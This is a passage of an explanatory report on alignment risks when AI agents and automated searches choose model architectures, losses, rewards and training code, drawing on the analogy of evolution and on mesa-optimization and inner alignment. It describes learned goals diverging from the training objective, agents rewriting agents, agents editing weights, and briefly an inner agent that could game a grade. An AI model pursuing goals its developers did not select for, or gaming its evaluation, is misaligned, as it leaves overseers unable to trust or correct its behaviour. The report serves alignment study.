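# Alignment risks of searching over AI architectures and training procedures

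## Two levels of optimization, in machine learning and in evolution

An AI model gets its behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it. Before training starts, someone has to make decisions such as how the model is structured, which data it is trained on and what score training should improve. Developers still make many of these decisions by hand, but they also search automatically by training models in many different ways and keeping the ways that work best. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) increasingly run this search.

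Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and biological evolution is a worrying precedent for searching over ways to train AI. Like that search, evolution worked at two levels. Natural selection changed genomes, and genomes set up brains that learn. Human brains came to pursue many things besides leaving descendants. Researchers disagree about whether searching over ways to train AI repeats the features of evolution that led to this result, carries a different risk, or adds little to the risks of training itself. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because different authors use the same terms for different levels.

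### Training and the training setup

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. For a language model, the usual task is to predict the next piece of a text. A formula called the loss turns the model's errors into a single number, and gradient descent, the standard method, lowers that number in small steps:

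new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss at the old weights)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Later stages of training may replace the loss with a reward, a score that is higher when the model's output is good.

The training setup is everything developers fix before the weights start to change: the architecture (the structure of the network), the optimizer (the rule for updating weights), the loss or reward, the mix of data and numerical settings such as the learning rate. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in eight sizes, each with its own setup. The smallest had 12 layers and a learning rate of 0.0006, while a version with 13 billion weights had 40 layers and a learning rate of 0.0001. Gradient descent found the weights in both cases, but it could not have found the number of layers or the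 learning rate, because developers have to set both before it can begin.

### The two-level problem

The inner loop trains one model's weights under a given setup, and the loss or reward it optimizes is the inner objective. The outer loop compares training runs and chooses or changes the setup. It ranks setups by an outer criterion, such as accuracy on examples the model did not see in training.

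Write s for a setup, L for the inner objective and w(s) for the weights that come out of training under s. Write V for the outer criterion. Then the two loops are:

Inner loop: w(s) ≈ the weights w that minimize L(w, s)

Outer loop: find the s that maximizes the expected value of V(w(s))

The outer loop uses an expected value because training involves chance. Two runs with the same setup but different random starting weights produce different final weights and different scores.

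*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) showed that this nested form covers two fields that had developed mostly apart. Hyperparameter optimization tunes the numerical settings of training, and meta-learning uses machine learning to improve a learning process. In hyperparameter optimization, the inner objective is typically the error on training data, and the outer criterion is the error on separate validation data. If both levels used the same examples, the outer loop could simply pick the setup that memorizes them best. Separating the data is only a partial protection, because an outer loop that keeps reusing its validation data can overfit to that data too, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns.

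V need not resemble the inner objective. It can measure speed, cost, the model's skill after further training or its behavior in a safety test. V affects the weights only through the choice of s, and gradient descent does not optimize the weights for V unless V is also part of the loss. Franceschi and colleagues describe a case in which two different sets of weights minimize the inner objective equally well but score differently on the outer one, so the inner loop may end at the worse one.

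### A small example

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier under three setups that differ only in how strongly they penalize large weights. The numbers are invented, and the training loss excludes the penalty so that the rows are comparable.

| Setup | Penalty on large weights | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.02 | 88% |
| B | Moderate | 0.09 | 93% |
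| C | Strong | 0.41 | 90% |

Setup A fits the training data most closely, but much of what it has learned is specific to those examples. The outer loop picks B when V is validation accuracy. A cautious developer would repeat each run a few times before trusting a three-point gap between B and C.

A real case shows how much the choice depends on V. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. They compared versions of a language model with 1.5 billion weights, each trained on 210 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The validation loss, where lower is better, was 2.6088 with the common default weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. An outer loop that ranks by validation loss would therefore keep 0.1. But developers seldom release a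 model straight from this first stage of training. After further training on reasoning tasks, the model with 0.3 did best, and even the model with 1.0 beat the default. This group had only four models, since a single run took two weeks on a machine with eight high-end chips, but smaller models that the researchers could test more thoroughly also did better with weight decay above the default.

This example involves no optimization error, because an outer loop that selected for low validation loss would have found a result with low validation loss.

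People have long run outer loops by hand. Automated ones range from trying settings at random to letting an AI agent rewrite the training code. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent rewrite training code to improve the training of a small language model. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster.

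### Evolution in the same terms

The genome can play the role of s. It specifies the brain's layout, the rules by which experience changes the connections between neurons, and the sensations, such as hunger, pain and sexual pleasure, that make some experiences rewarding and others not. Learning within a lifetime is the inner loop, the innate rewards are its inner objective, and an adult's brain corresponds to w(s).

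The outer criterion is inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, including those carried by relatives. Nobody wrote this criterion down or computed it. Selection consists only of genomes that left more copies becoming more common. The analogy with machine learning is also loose because a developer's setup includes the data, while a genome has little influence on the world its carrier is born into.

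Contraception is the standard example of the two levels diverging. For most of the human past, sexual desire led to children often enough that genes for strong desire spread. With contraception, people can have the reward of sex without having children. A childless couple could still help spread their genes by helping to raise nieces and nephews, but few people use contraception for that reason, and most do not consider the spread of their genes at all when deciding.

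### Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses the example of the decision not to have children to introduce terms that later writers adopted. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because it does not search. Gradient descent is an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights. The paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the loss or reward it works on the base objective, which is the same as the inner objective above.

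A trained network may itself be an optimizer. It might, for instance, predict the results of several plans and select the one it rates highest. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the standard it uses to rate its options the mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify this objective, and training keeps whatever produced good results on the training data, so the mesa-objective may differ from the base objective. Inner alignment is the problem of closing this gap, and outer alignment is the problem of closing the one between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.

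On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described a developer who trains a model to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The model later faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may head for the end or for the arrow, and the developer could not have predicted which from its behaviour in training, because both goals led to the same moves there.

### Two readings of the analogy

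In the 2019 paper, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. On this first reading, evolution corresponds to gradient descent and a brain to a trained network. Hubinger and colleagues did not rely heavily on the comparison. In a footnote, they call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a divergence can exist, but say they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

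The second reading places evolution one level higher, as a search over training setups. Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* sets out the analogy behind this reading (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind). The genome matches the code that a programmer writes to train a model, learning within a life matches the training run, and how an adult thinks and acts matches the trained model. Nothing in Byrnes's picture matches evolution itself, because engineers write the code. An automated outer loop would fill that role if engineers handed part of their work to it. Byrnes thought it plausible that developers would do so, but he had in mind searches that adjust "a handful of legible adjustable parameters" in a design that people had made and understood. An agent that edits training code, like Karpathy's, has more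 freedom than that, though people can still read the code it writes.

Contraception illustrates something different under each reading. On the first, humans are a model trained in the ancestral environment that now meets unfamiliar inputs, like the maze-solver that finds the arrow in the wrong place. Pope (2023) objected in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that no living person was trained in the ancestral environment. Each brain starts from scratch and learns from the world around it, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs with nearly the same setup and very different data.

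The objection is right about how brains learn, and it changes what the analogy can support. If evolution resembles gradient descent, its record is relevant to all AI training. If it resembles an outer loop that searches over architectures and training procedures, its record is most relevant to developers who run such searches, and more so the more of the design they leave to the search.

That reading also contains two gaps, where the first has one. The innate rewards differ from fitness, and what adults care about differs from the innate rewards. For example, many people would refuse a drug that promised constant pleasure at the cost of their family. Only the second gap is a matter of inner alignment as Hubinger and colleagues define it. They mention "meta-optimizers", systems that tune the base optimizer, but set them aside as a different subject.

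### A third level, inside the trained model

Modern language models also adapt after training has ended. Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could perform a task from a few dozen examples in its input, such as English sentences with their French translations, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. They left open how much the model learns something new in such cases and how much it recognizes a pattern from its training. Reasoning models add a second process at this level by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. They can try and reject several approaches along the way.

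Models do not normally retain what they learn this way. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) described deployed language models as largely static apart from in-context learning, and compared them to patients who cannot form new long-term memories. Humans have no equally distinct third level, because thinking through a problem changes the brain, so reasoning and lifetime learning are not separate processes.

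Brown and colleagues call in-context learning the "inner loop" and the training of weights the outer one, and *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on language and neural networks, does the same. For a search over training setups, it fits better to use these terms one level up, so that the inner loop is always the training of weights. The review also equates in-context learning with mesa-optimization. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this holds only if the model is searching for something that scores well on an objective of its own, so a model that merely continues a pattern would not qualify.

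| What changes | Name used here | Name in Hubinger and colleagues | Name in Brown and colleagues | Counterpart in evolution (second reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training setup | Outer loop | Meta-optimizer | None | Selection of genomes |
| The weights | Inner loop | Base optimizer | Outer loop | Learning within a life |
| The text in the model's context | In-context learning and reasoning | Mesa-optimizer, if the model searches by an objective of its own | Inner loop | Thinking, with no sharp boundary from learning |

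## How the search methods work

An outer loop can shape a model only through the parts of the training setup it is allowed to change, and only toward results that its score measures. Some outer loops try a few learning rates, while others let an AI agent rewrite the reward during training. A few copy or edit the weights, which makes them harder to distinguish from the inner loop. The methods fall into five families, and the newer ones reuse many techniques from the older ones.

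### Hyperparameter search

In hyperparameter search, a developer chooses which numerical settings to adjust and sets a range for each. The search trains a model with each combination it tries and scores that model with a single number, usually its accuracy or loss on validation data.

Random search draws combinations independently and keeps the best one. The runs can happen in parallel, but none of them uses the results of another. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the score of each untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then tries a combination with a high predicted score or high uncertainty. This usually takes fewer runs than random search, but the search has to wait for results before choosing again, which is impractical if a run lasts for weeks. An evolutionary search keeps a population of combinations.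 *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review of the field, divides the process into creating a random population, selecting parents by their scores and producing the next generation from them.

None of these methods modifies the weights directly. Each run starts from new random weights, so only the settings of a successful run carry over to later runs.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed passing on the weights as well. In one version, which they used for game-playing agents, the procedure runs as follows:

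1. Start a population of 10 to 80 models with random weights and random settings.
2. Train each model by gradient descent for a while (in these experiments, for one to ten million steps of play).
3. Score each model on the outer criterion and rank the population.
4. If a model is in the lowest 20%, overwrite its weights and settings with those of a random model from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied setting by either 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random.
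6. Go back to step 2 until training ends, then keep the model with the highest score.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrated the benefit of copying with a problem that has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0.9. The true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), but gradient descent can only work on a stand-in, 1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²), where h₁ and h₂ are the settings. A run with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 brings a to zero, never moves b and ends with a score of about 0.4. A run with the settings swapped brings b to zero, never moves a and ends with the same score. Under population-based training, the weaker of the two runs copied the better one every four steps, so the same weights could be trained under both settings in turn, and they reached the best possible score. Most of the gain came from the copying, and the random changes to the settings added little.

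The method also helped on harder problems. On a set of three-dimensional game levels, a population of 40 agents reached 106% of human performance on average, compared with 93% for random search with the same number of agents. In machine translation, the outer criterion was BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations and which gradient descent cannot normally optimize directly. The method achieved a BLEU score of 22.65 on test data, up from 22.30 with carefully hand-tuned settings.

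Copying weights differs from biological evolution, in which children do not inherit what their parents' brains have learned. Jaderberg and colleagues compared their method to "Lamarckian" algorithms, named after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Copying weights also lets the outer criterion V act more directly on a model. In random search, V selects a setup, and training then determines the weights. In population-based training, V also selects among trained weights, many times during a run. If some weights produce behavior that scores well on V but does not affect the loss, those weights spread through the population.

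Frequent selection also favors models that score well now over models that would score well later, which is why *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the method as greedy. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of a run before lowering it. Lowering it early tends to bring a quick gain, so models whose rate drops early can take over the population and leave it performing worse at the end.

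### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search changes the structure of the network, including the kinds of layers, their sizes and the connections between them. It normally scores each candidate network by its validation accuracy. In early versions, only the inner training loop changed the weights.

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that a string of symbols can describe a network's structure. They built a controller, a small recurrent network (one that works through a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward), which wrote out such strings one choice at a time. After the inner loop had trained the network that a string described, the controller received a reward based on its validation accuracy. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, then made the choices behind high rewards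 more likely:

J(θ) = the expected reward R of architectures drawn from a controller with weights θ

The search adjusts the controller's weights in the direction that increases J. It trained 12,800 image classifiers, up to 800 at a time on as many chips, and took two weeks according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field. The best design had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, about as good as the best human designs at the time.

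An evolutionary search did about as well with a simpler method. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used a population of 100 trained networks. At each step, the program drew 25 at random and chose the most accurate as the parent. It made one small random change to the parent's architecture, such as moving a connection or swapping one operation for another, then trained the result from scratch and added it to the population. It also removed the oldest network, however good it was. Removing the oldest network limits the influence of luck, because a mediocre architecture that scored well once can stay in the population only if its descendants score well in their own training runs. After 20,000 networks, the search produced a design that, at a larger size, set a record on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark.

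People had already made many of the decisions in both searches. Real and colleagues searched over designs for two small building blocks, each made of five pairs of operations from a fixed list. People had fixed how the blocks stack into a full network and chosen its size by hand. The search had much less freedom than biological evolution, which could change any part of an organism's genome.

#### Weight sharing

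Both searches trained thousands of networks, measured their accuracy, and then discarded the weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by building one large network that contained every candidate as a part. A controller chose which parts to switch on. The program alternated between training the shared weights on training data with the controller frozen and training the controller on validation accuracy with the weights frozen. One of the search spaces contained about 1.6 × 10²⁹ possible networks, yet a search took less than 16 hours on a single chip, reducing computation more than a thousandfold. The best design was then trained from scratch.

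With weight sharing, the outer loop scores each candidate using weights that many other candidates also use. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) points out that the method assumes the ranking under shared weights is valid, or at least good enough to find one of the best candidates. Candidates can interfere with one another during training, so an architecture that would do well if trained alone may score poorly.

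#### Current uses

Developers of large language models now use architecture search mainly to make trained models smaller and faster. For example, *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, starts with a finished "parent" model and prepares several lower-compute versions of some of its layers. The method scores each version for quality, then solves an optimization problem to pick one version per layer within limits on memory and speed. This avoids training a full model for every combination.

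*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), also from NVIDIA, combined architecture search with training to shrink a parent model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion. A distillation loss measured how well the smaller model reproduced the parent's outputs, and a second loss measured how far the model was from its size budget. Both losses trained the component that chose the architecture, but only the distillation loss trained the model's weights. The size budget could therefore influence the weights only through the choice of architecture, as an outer criterion normally does.

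*Super Apriel* (2026) applies weight sharing to a language model. The model's layers contain several alternative mechanisms for relating a word to earlier text, some faster than others, and all of them learn to imitate a frozen teacher model. Users can then choose a combination that runs as fast as they need. In these projects, the search starts from a model that already has its abilities and tendencies, and training pushes the result to resemble that model. This leaves less room for new behavior than a search that trains every candidate from random weights.

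Language models have also begun to design the space that a search explores. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model proposed and tested complete networks for a task until it stopped making progress. It then turned its best network into a frame with replaceable parts and wrote several alternatives for each part. An evolutionary search in the style of Real and colleagues looked for the best combination. With at most 320 candidates per task, the system beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks. On one task, classifying images projected onto a sphere, the search reduced the error from 45.08% for the language model's own best design to 38.71%. The main comparison used one run per task, so some of the narrower wins may be due to chance.

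### Meta-learning

Meta-learning aims for a model that learns new tasks quickly. The best-known method is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. MAML searches for good starting weights. For a task i with loss Lᵢ, it makes two nested updates:

Inner update: wᵢ = w − α × ∇Lᵢ(w)

Outer update: w ← w − β × ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(wᵢ)

Here w stands for the starting weights, α and β are step sizes, and ∇ means the slope with respect to w. The inner update adapts the weights to a task with a few examples. The outer update tests the adapted weights on other examples from the same task, adds up the losses over several tasks and changes the starting weights to reduce the total. Since wᵢ depends on w, the calculation has to follow the effect of w through the inner update:

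slope of Lᵢ(wᵢ) with respect to w = (I − αHᵢ) × (slope of Lᵢ at wᵢ)

The matrix Hᵢ describes how the slope of the loss changes around w, and I is the identity matrix. Finn and colleagues found that leaving out Hᵢ, which reduces the amount of computation, lowered accuracy only slightly on an image-recognition test.

A made-up example with one weight shows how MAML's result differs from that of ordinary training. Task A has the loss 5w², which is lowest at w = 0. Task B has the loss ½(w − 5)², which is lowest at w = 5. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at about w = 0.45, because A's loss rises much faster than B's away from its minimum. Now let MAML take one inner step with α = 0.1. On task A, this step leads exactly to w = 0 from any starting point, so only task B affects the outer updates, which move the starting weight to 5. The loss on A before adaptation is then 125, but this doesn't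 affect training because MAML's objective includes only the loss after adaptation. Selection on genomes is similar in that a newborn's behavior matters for fitness only so far as it helps the newborn survive and develop into an adult that reproduces.

MAML changes the weights directly but not the learning rule, since each task still uses gradient descent. In 2016, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, and Duan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, instead trained recurrent networks whose inputs included the network's previous action and the reward it brought. Suppose such a network plays two slot machines with unknown odds. It gets a fixed number of pulls, called an episode, and then faces a new pair of machines with different odds. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights over many episodes to increase the total reward. Because the better machine varies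 from episode to episode, the network does better if it tries both and then stays with the one that pays more.

After training, the researchers froze the weights, but the networks still adapted to new machines through their memory, which changes with every pull. In this report's terms, training these networks takes only an inner loop, and their adaptation within an episode is at the same level as in-context learning in language models. Ordinary training can therefore produce a network that learns, without any search over training setups.

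### Learned optimizers and discovered learning rules

Most optimizers are short formulas that people wrote. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a trained function u, which has adjustable numbers θ of its own:

new weights = u(old weights, slope of the loss, other information; θ)

The outer loop adjusts θ so that training runs that use u reach a lower loss. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) used a tiny network with about 1,000 adjustable numbers as u and applied it separately to every weight of an image classifier. The network's inputs included the current slope, averages of past slopes and how far training had advanced, and its outputs set the direction and size of the change to each weight. The network affected every step of the inner loop, but people still chose the classifier's loss.

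#### Why long training runs cause trouble

One way to improve θ is to calculate the gradient of the final loss with respect to θ, which requires tracing the effect of θ through every step of a training run. This gradient can become extremely large as runs get longer.

The simplest case has one weight w with the loss ½w² and a starting value of 1, and the only thing to learn is the learning rate η. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − η). After T steps:

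final loss = ½(1 − η)^(2T)

slope of the final loss with respect to η = −T(1 − η)^(2T−1)

After 100 steps, the slope is about 0.00000008 with η = 1.9 and about 17 billion with η = 2.1. This small change in the learning rate has such a large effect because, at η = 2.1, w overshoots zero by a larger distance at each step, and this growth compounds over 100 steps. In a real network, each step has a matrix in place of the factor (1 − η), and the product of these matrices can also grow exponentially with the number of steps.

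Metz and colleagues also found that small changes to training could produce very different networks. They trained a small network for 40 steps with learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and kept every source of randomness the same. The runs began alike but gradually diverged. Gradients are of little use to an outer loop when training is this sensitive.

A common remedy was to trace the effect of θ over only short stretches of a run. This kept the gradients manageable but biased them toward setups that do well in the short term. In one test, the learning rate began close to its best value, but using short stretches drove it down and made the results worse. Population-based training can make the same kind of error by lowering the learning rate too early, because it also selects for short-term performance.

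Metz and colleagues instead averaged the outer loss over small random changes to θ, which smooths out the cliffs. They estimated the slope of the averaged loss in two ways and gave more weight to whichever estimate was less noisy at the time. The resulting learned optimizer trained its target networks faster than well-tuned standard optimizers did, although those networks had only three layers.

#### VeLO and discovered learning rules

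In 2022, Metz and other Google researchers scaled up the idea with VeLO, a learned optimizer that they trained on a wide range of tasks using about 4,000 chip-months of computing. They reported that it needed no tuning and often beat tuned standard optimizers, but that it did worse on models and training runs much larger than those it had learned from. When Rezk and colleagues re-tested VeLO in 2023, it was not reliably faster than its competitors, and it did have a setting that needed tuning.

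A discovered learning rule can change what a model is trained to do, whereas VeLO changes how training reduces a given loss. Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a rule for reinforcement learning in *Nature* in October 2025. Most reinforcement learning algorithms specify what an agent should predict, such as the future reward from its current position, and how it should adjust its behavior accordingly. Oh and colleagues instead used a second network, which took in the agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions and produced the targets that the agent was trained toward. Some of the predictions had no meaning assigned in advance, so the outer loop had to find a use for them. The second network learned from the rewards that agents collected after it had trained them.

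The resulting rule did better than hand-designed ones on 57 Atari games, and it also worked well on games not used to discover it. The search resembles evolution more closely than any hyperparameter search does. Its outer loop optimizes for game reward and produces the targets that the inner loop trains toward, much as natural selection produced innate rewards.

### Automated ML research

In the fifth family, a language model proposes changes to code. Almost any part of a training setup exists as code, so the search may cover the architecture, optimizer, loss, reward and data at once. In the basic cycle, the model proposes a change, a program runs it, an evaluation scores the result, and the system keeps the change if the score is good enough.

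Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project from 2026, which ran the 700 experiments in two days, uses one of the simplest search methods. According to *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU*, the agent edits a single file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure. It then trains a small language model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts validation text. The agent keeps the edit if the result improves and discards it otherwise. Every run starts from new weights, so only code passes from one run to the next. The short runs bias the search toward edits that improve early progress, since the agent never measures what an edit would do over a week of training.

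Other projects let agents work on a narrower part of the setup for longer. The company Prime Intellect gave two coding agents a benchmark that asks for a certain validation loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents could change the optimizer, the starting weights and some numerical settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they made about 10,000 runs in two weeks in May 2026, and that the better one needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

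Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (May 2025) keeps a population of programs. A person marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies the code that scores it. Language models receive several earlier programs with their scores and propose edits, and AlphaEvolve adds the edited programs to the population. One of its discoveries sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models. This shortened training but did not change what the models learned, because the faster code computed the same thing.

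A language model can also write an inner objective. Sakana AI lists two examples among its own projects. In 2024, a language model wrote a new loss for training models on human preferences, after several generations of proposals and tests. In 2025, the company's ShinkaEvolve system found a loss that improves how a model divides work among its specialized parts. Both losses were then used directly to train models' weights.

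#### Agents that rewrite agents

Some systems search over the code around a model rather than over how the model is trained. This code manages the model's memory, its tools and the order in which it tries things. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code. Later agents can branch off from any earlier one, including agents with mediocre scores. Its success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, while the weights of the underlying language model stayed the same.

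Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a similar system with an explicit pair of loops. An inner agent works on a set of research tasks within a fixed budget and sees a public score for each attempt. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The grade that decides whether a rewrite survives comes from separate, private data:

grade of an agent = average private score of the solutions it hands in

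Keeping the two scores separate makes it harder for the inner agent to game the grade. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, the system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The agent that wrote the rewrites did not change during this run, although the paper's title refers to recursive self-improvement. When Srikanth and colleagues later gave that job to one of the improved agents, it produced further improvements, but they could not tell whether it was better at the job than the original. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish repeated optimization from recursive self-improvement, which requires the system to get better at making improvements. They find some evidence of this in limited settings, but none yet of improvement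 that reliably accelerates.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports a way to improve the proposer itself, a language model that writes machine learning programs by drafting a new program, improving one, debugging one or combining two. The developers trained the model on the outcomes of such edits, so that it became more likely to propose edits that work. With the same search procedure, its medal rate on a set of machine learning competitions rose from 39% to 61%. In this system, the outer loop has its own trained weights, separate from those of the models it produces.

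#### AutoRL

Most of these systems wait for a training run to finish and then start another. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that changes a reinforcement learning run while it is going on, as a human researcher might. The system divides the work among eight agents. Four watch the run: one follows the numerical health of training, one reads the model's outputs and rewards, one tracks test results, and one looks for slowdowns and crashes. If any of them reports a problem or a lack of progress, three more agents look for a solution. One suggests adjustments to existing settings, another looks for new methods, and the third searches for bugs and weak arguments.

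These three agents work separately and then criticize one another's proposals, for at most five rounds. They can test a proposal with little compute, for example by applying a new reward rule to old outputs. Each agent ranks the surviving proposals, at most two go to a final vote, and an eighth agent decides whether to apply the winner. Some changes can take effect while training continues. For others, the system must stop the run, edit the code and resume from a saved copy of the weights.

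AutoRL is allowed to change the reward, the loss, the choice of data and the training code, but not the test it uses to measure progress. People keep control of the task, the budget and access to new data. AutoRL does not edit the weights directly, but training under each new setup continues from the current weights. The final model is therefore the product of a series of setups, each chosen in response to what the model had learned under the previous one.

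Many of AutoRL's useful changes fixed the reward. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues deliberately started with a crude program for grading mathematical answers and left out a common safeguard that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting point. AutoRL fixed how the grader handled multiple-choice options, multi-part answers, and units, and added the missing safeguard. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.2%, while a run that kept the original setup fell to 56.1%.

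In another experiment, with a model of four billion weights, AutoRL's version solved 66.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, against 46.7% for a fixed setup. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is six problems, but AutoRL also led on the other eight benchmarks. The agents made 131 initial proposals in this run and applied 20 changes, four of which they later withdrew. AutoRL mostly refined a method that people had designed. Three of the proposals would have redesigned the learning rule, but none of those reached the training run.

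Tang and colleagues also let a single general-purpose coding agent supervise the same model. The agent improved most of the mathematics results, but the model scored 37.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with a baseline of 55.9%, and its score on a basic programming test dropped by half. An outer loop that measures only mathematical accuracy would not detect such losses.

#### Rewriting the network during training

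*Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (doubleAI, November 2026) presents early results from an agent that inspects the inside of a network during training and can alter the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. The agent looks for something the network is failing to learn, writes several small programs that might supply it, and inserts the best one as a new layer. doubleAI calls these programs code layers. Gradient descent continues to train the rest of the network and also determines how much the network relies on each code layer.

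One experiment used CLRS-Text, a set of problems in which a model carries out classical algorithms such as sorting. A normally trained network solved problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. This fits how programs work, since a correct program applies the same rule to inputs of any size, while gradient descent may find a shortcut that works only on the training data. In a different experiment, doubleAI found that layers the agent added during training had a different effect from the same layers present from the start.

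The company also used a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as the agent and had it work on itself. With a code layer that read the model's internal states, the model's accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%.

Evolution cannot do this, because a genome cannot inspect a brain and add the structure it turns out to lack. The method also makes the distinction between a training setup and its result less clear, because the finished network contains layers that an agent wrote in response to the network's training. People can read the code of these layers, though doubleAI describes many of them as "alien".

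Agents can also improve a model by editing its weights directly, without running a training loop. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to do this with a small language model. The agent found a fault that made the model repeat itself while reasoning and corrected it by changing 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This differs from the usual outer loop, which chooses a setup and leaves training to set the weights.

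### The five families compared

| Family | What the search changes | Signal | Number of candidates | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | Numerical settings; population-based training also copies weights | Validation score or game reward | 10 to 80 models at a time in Jaderberg and colleagues | Choose the settings, their ranges and the score |
| Neural architecture search | Network structure; current versions often start from a trained model's weights | Validation accuracy or similarity to a parent model, often with limits on size and speed | 12,800 in Zoph and Le; 20,000 in Real and colleagues; up to 320 per task in Jeong and colleagues | Define the possible structures, or have a language model do so |
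| Meta-learning | Starting weights, or the weights of a network that learns within an episode | Loss after adaptation, or total reward in an episode | One set of weights, adjusted over many tasks | Choose the tasks and the learning rule |
| Learned optimizers and learning rules | The function that updates the weights or sets the targets of training | Loss or reward in the training runs that use the function | One function, adjusted over many training runs | Choose the tasks and the function's inputs and outputs |
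| Automated ML research | Code, including architecture, loss, reward and data | Validation or benchmark score | 99 rewrites in Srikanth and colleagues; 131 proposals in Tang and colleagues; about 10,000 runs at Prime Intellect | Set the task, the budget, the score and what the agents may edit |

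## The view that outer loops would repeat evolution's failure

A search by an agent that can rewrite a model's reward, loss and architecture is more like evolution than a search over learning rates is, because it can change more. On the pessimistic view, such a search could fail as evolution did, by producing capable minds with goals that the search never selected for. No single author has set out this argument in full. Most writers who use evolution as a warning compare it with gradient descent, and only a few mention searches over training setups. The strongest case therefore has to combine their arguments and extend some of them from training weights to choosing setups.

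### Five features of evolution

Five features of natural selection help to explain why human goals differ from fitness:

1. Selection depended only on outcomes. A gene for attachment to children spread if more children survived, whatever the parents thought or felt.
2. Selection shaped how brains learn and what they find rewarding. It did not set an adult's values, which also depend on experience.
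3. Fitness was not among the rewards. Brains respond to sugar, pain and affection, but no sense organ detects how many copies of a gene exist.
4. Learning within a life did far more optimization than selection did. A genome changes slightly from one generation to the next, while a brain revises its connections for decades.
5. Nothing corrected a life under way. If people pursued something useless for reproduction, they left fewer descendants, but no process stepped in to change their goals.

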